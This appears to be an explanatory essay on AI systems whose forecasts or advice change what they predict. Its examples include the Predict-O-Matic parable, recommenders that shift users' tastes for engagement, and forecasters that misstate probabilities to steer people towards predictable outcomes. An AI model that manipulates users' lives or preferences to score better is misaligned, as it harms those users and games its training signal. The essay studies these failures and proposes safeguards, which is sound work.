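Suppose a company has 100 versions of an assistant that differ in how much they teach people and, independently, in how much they narrow people's lives. The effect of teaching on the score has a standard deviation of 1 point across versions, and the effect of narrowing has a standard deviation of 3 points. If both effects are normally distributed, the best-scoring version will be about 7.9 points above average, with about 7.1 of those points coming from narrowing and only 0.8 from teaching. A version picked at random would, on average, narrow people's lives no more than the others do.

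Training can repeat this kind of selection thousands of times. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that economic competition can also select for systems that influence what they predict. A published score can become a target even if developers never train on it, when customers choose the highest-ranked assistant.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The story is about a machine trained only to predict accurately. If it predicts that share prices will rise, people buy shares, which pushes prices up. The characters argue about whether such a machine could end up steering the world towards outcomes it can predict.

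One reader replied that the machine might treat its own forecasts like anything else in the world, so while working out a forecast, it wouldn't know that this forecast was about to change the outcome. Another answered that training could produce the behaviour anyway, because if forecasts affect the data that developers later use to score the machine, training will favour versions whose forecasts come true. This reader agreed that the problem would probably not arise if developers trained the machine only on data it couldn't affect, and then stopped updating it.

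Demski gave an example in which nobody plans anything. A man often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts. This makes his behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions work even better as suggestions. Nadia's year could happen in much the same way.

### Experiments with simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a program to influence the thing it is predicting. In one test, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became easier to predict next time. The program could therefore improve its later score by accepting a worse one first.

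Programs almost never did this with ordinary training but often did with population-based training, even though the task and the measure of accuracy were the same. In population-based training, developers train many copies side by side and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best.

The researchers also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built these influences into the simulation, so the result shows that training can exploit them but doesn't show how strong they are on real sites.

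As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each program between copies of its environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the small tests but not on the simulated news site. The equivalent for Nadia would be a different assistant every day, and real users would then lose an assistant that knows them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people whose tastes changed with what they saw. People with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The table shows how much people valued their choices, judged by three sets of tastes.

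| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. It can also discourage good changes, such as discovering a love of opera, because these also move people away from their original tastes.

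### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight rules for serving people whose preferences change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

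Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which rewards the system immediately and loses users' trust later. Judging a system by people's final preferences lets it change them freely, while using their first preferences can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Another rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Under that rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case.

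Carroll and colleagues found faults in all eight rules, so testers can't settle whether the assistant harmed Nadia just by asking her in December whether she is content. A year of routine may have changed what she wants, and in January she might have been appalled by that change.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Predictions can do harm even when nobody trains a system on the outcomes it has changed. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst chances, so they no longer get treated. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has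 stopped treating the people it could help.

With invented figures, the result might be:

| Tumour | Alive after six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive after six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (not treated) |

Researchers often judge such models by the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are equally large, the additional deaths raise this measure from 0.60 to 0.71, which makes the model appear to have improved.

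A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for a group in which 20 per cent survived. But calibration would also get worse if doctors used a prediction to save lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have improved treatment. Either nobody's treatment changed, or the treatment made no difference to the patients for whom it changed.

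A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that gives some patients less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, so doctors don't offer them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. Better machines might save these patients, but the hospital won't find out unless some of them get one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A trial of an assistant should likewise compare its users with other people on how their lives go, as well as on how well they forecast.

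### Sealing some forecasts at random

Testers can measure how much a forecast influences the outcome by withholding it from some of the people it concerns. A sealed prediction is one that testers record but hide from everyone who could act on it until the outcome is known.

Suppose an AI forecasts that each of 200 nurses will rate her wellbeing at 7 after six months in a new job. A computer picks 100 at random to hear the forecast, and testers keep it sealed from the rest. Six months later, the nurses who heard it average 6.8, and the others average 6.1. The forecast was 0.2 points too high on average for the first group and 0.9 too high for the second, so hearing it raised the nurses' ratings by 0.7 points and made the forecast look more accurate.

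If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of this difference is 1.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of disclosure therefore runs from about 0.3 to 1.1 points.

Disclosing the forecast may have made the nurses happier. If so, the company has a reason to keep disclosing such forecasts, but it can't use the 7 as evidence that its AI predicts accurately. Disclosing a gloomy forecast could also make it more accurate, by making people miserable.

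This experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the nurses had heard a different number. Past records may not show it either, because a nurse who gets a forecast of 5 usually differs from one who gets a 7. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that random variation in the forecasts can separate the effect of a forecast from the effects of the facts it is based on. Testers could add or subtract half a point at random, but they would knowingly give people less accurate numbers.

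Rounding can help without this dishonesty. A nurse whose forecast is 6.49 hears "6" and one whose forecast is 6.51 hears "7", although the two nurses are almost alike. Either method works only if testers record what each person heard.

Other people may act on a forecast too. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay about AI that infers people's mental states, recommends treating inference, disclosure and action as separate steps. Testers could seal some forecasts, show others only to the nurse, and let her manager use the rest to decide who gets extra support. They shouldn't seal a forecast that someone may be in danger.

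### Rewarding only sealed forecasts

Sealing can also change what an AI learns to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions but gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Now and then a random event hides its answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the AI's reward is zero. Its reward is

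R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the forecast, F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer was sealed and 0 if it wasn't. The AI does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because it is rewarded only for sealed answers, which nobody reads.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. When the AI published a forecast, a company's profit became 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been plus 0.6 times the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the correct sealed forecast is 6, but publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The AI's error fell to zero for sealed forecasts but not for published ones.

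The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5, the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x. Investors would be right to believe it, but it reflects their own reaction more than it reflects the company. *Predicting perverse donors* gives a more extreme example. A donor has written a cheque for £1 million but will replace it with one for £1 less than whatever the charity predicts, so the only accurate prediction is that he will give nothing.

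A counterfactual oracle learns slowly because it gets feedback only on the answers that developers seal, which might be 5 per cent of the total. The outcome also has to occur when the answer is sealed, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment without seeing the answer. The method also requires that nobody asks a second AI the same question, which would be difficult to enforce if a nurse could ask ChatGPT.

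*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are sealed only in the AI's model of the world. Developers wouldn't have to withhold real answers, but they would depend on that model to represent correctly what happens when nobody reads an answer.

None of this would have prevented Nadia's narrow life, because the assistant influenced her through its daily advice, not through a forecast. Developers could use separate systems for advice and forecasts, and never reward the adviser for the accuracy of any forecast about its users. The adviser would then lose feedback that might have helped it teach.

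### Separate forecasts for each choice

When a forecast affects an outcome only by changing a decision, testers can ask for a forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, few people will be infected, and if a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, many people will be. No single forecast is right, but the pair "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

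For Nadia, this means one forecast for the ward and another for the training company. However, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may then steer her towards the more predictable job. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. One option has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome and the other has 25. An honest forecaster would lead the person to choose the first option and would get an expected Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 20 per cent chance, the person chooses the second, and the expected score improves to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. (The original example uses the logarithmic score, with the same result.)

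Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each one's reward being the difference between its own score and the average of the others'. An easier question then helps them all equally, so none gains by steering the person towards it. Hudson proves that this gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the best option, and reports that it worked in a toy environment. But the main proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two real assistants might share a mistaken belief about hospital training companies, and competition between them wouldn't correct it.

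### Other people, other events and other judges

The nurses could also forecast the wellbeing of people at another hospital who never hear the forecasts. This removes the forecast's influence, but it tests how well the nurses know others, not themselves. The people at the other hospital should not be using the same assistant, because it could make their lives more predictable too.

Testing only people who hear forecasts can be misleading. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study cases where predictions affect an app's existing users, its potential users or both. In the worst case for learning, existing users make the predictions come true while people in general make them false. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the more a prediction changes the world, the less people can learn from the results.

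Test questions about events that participants can't influence, such as a national election, are safer. If people who practised with an assistant improve on questions about their own lives but not on these, the assistant may have changed their lives rather than improved their skill. But it may also have taught them about themselves but nothing about politics, so the result suggests that the assistant influenced their lives without proving it.

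Independent raters can help show whether a forecast changed a person's life or only her answers. In the example with the 200 nurses, colleagues who hadn't seen the forecasts could rate how each nurse seemed to be doing. A difference between the two groups' ratings would suggest that disclosure had changed more than how the nurses used the scale. If the colleagues noticed no difference, the nurses might still feel better in ways that colleagues can't see. According to the essay on mental states, a clinician who has already received an AI's classification is no longer independent. Colleagues would lose their independence in the same way if a nurse told them about her forecast.

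Testers can also report how people's lives went. These invented results compare Nadia's narrow year with a year in which another assistant taught her to forecast:

| | At the start | After the narrow year | After the other year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of her forecasts | 225 | 16 | 180 |
| The same error if she always predicts her average | 225 | 16 | 225 |
| Average mood | 65 | 50 | 68 |
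| People she saw socially in a month | 24 | 6 | 27 |

The narrow year looks far better if you read only the first row. The second row shows that she learned to beat a simple forecast only in the other year, and the last two rows show what she lost in the narrow year. The table can't show whether she wanted a quieter life, so somebody should ask her, preferably in January as well.

### Forecasts people make about themselves

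Testers can seal an AI's forecast about Nadia so that she doesn't see it, but she will know any forecast she makes herself. To measure whether asking for a forecast affects the outcome, testers can ask a randomly chosen group and compare them with everyone else. If the people they ask later average 6.8 and the others average 6.1, asking raised the average by 0.7. However, testers can score forecasts only from the people they asked.

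Comparing the groups recovers some of this information. If the people asked predicted 7 on average, the others would probably have predicted about 7 too, because the groups were assigned at random. The others' actual average was 6.1, which suggests that such forecasts would be about 0.9 too high on average if asking for them didn't affect the outcome. Testers still can't tell which individuals would have been right or whether they would have ranked their options correctly. People also form expectations about a new job even when nobody asks.

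Testers could ask in the morning for a forecast about that evening, which would leave less time for the forecast to influence the outcome. This would make the test cleaner but less useful to someone like Nadia, who is planning years ahead. Testers could also assign her one of several small experiences at random. Her forecasts then couldn't affect which one she has, but they could still affect how much she enjoys it.

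### Empowerment as a different target

If rewarding accuracy can make people's lives narrower, developers might reward an assistant for widening them. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how many different outcomes someone can reliably bring about. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about what happens afterwards:

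empowerment = maximum of I(A; S)

Here A is her action, S is the later situation, I is the information that A and S give about each other, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach. Nadia's empowerment is then 3 bits if she can reach eight results and 1 bit if she can reach two. It is lower if her actions often fail or have random results.

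The assistant from the narrow year would do badly on this measure if it left Nadia without friends, savings or qualifications that she needed for other kinds of life. An assistant can also increase someone's empowerment without working out what she wants. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants this way for simple computer tasks.

Empowerment also has problems as a training target. The basic measure gives a choice among eight brands of cereal the same score as a choice among eight careers, so an assistant could score well by adding trivial choices. Developers could count only outcomes that matter, but then they would have to decide which ones do, which brings back the problem of changing preferences.

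Some good choices also close off others. If Nadia has a child, or promises to stay with an employer for three years, she can no longer easily do some things. An assistant rewarded for keeping her options open might discourage her from committing to anything. Measuring her options over a longer period could help, since three years of training may lead to more options later, but a person may want to keep a promise even if it never leads to more options.

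Giving Nadia more options can also leave other people with fewer. An assistant that always gets Nadia her first choice of shifts increases her empowerment but leaves her colleagues with the night shifts. Developers could add up everyone's empowerment, but they would have to decide how to weigh one person's against another's.

Finally, many of her new options may depend on the assistant. If it handles her applications, budget and correspondence, she can achieve far more while she has it, and perhaps less than before if she loses it. Testers would need to measure what she can achieve with and without it. They could use these results as a warning sign alongside accuracy and wellbeing, without training the assistant to improve these results.
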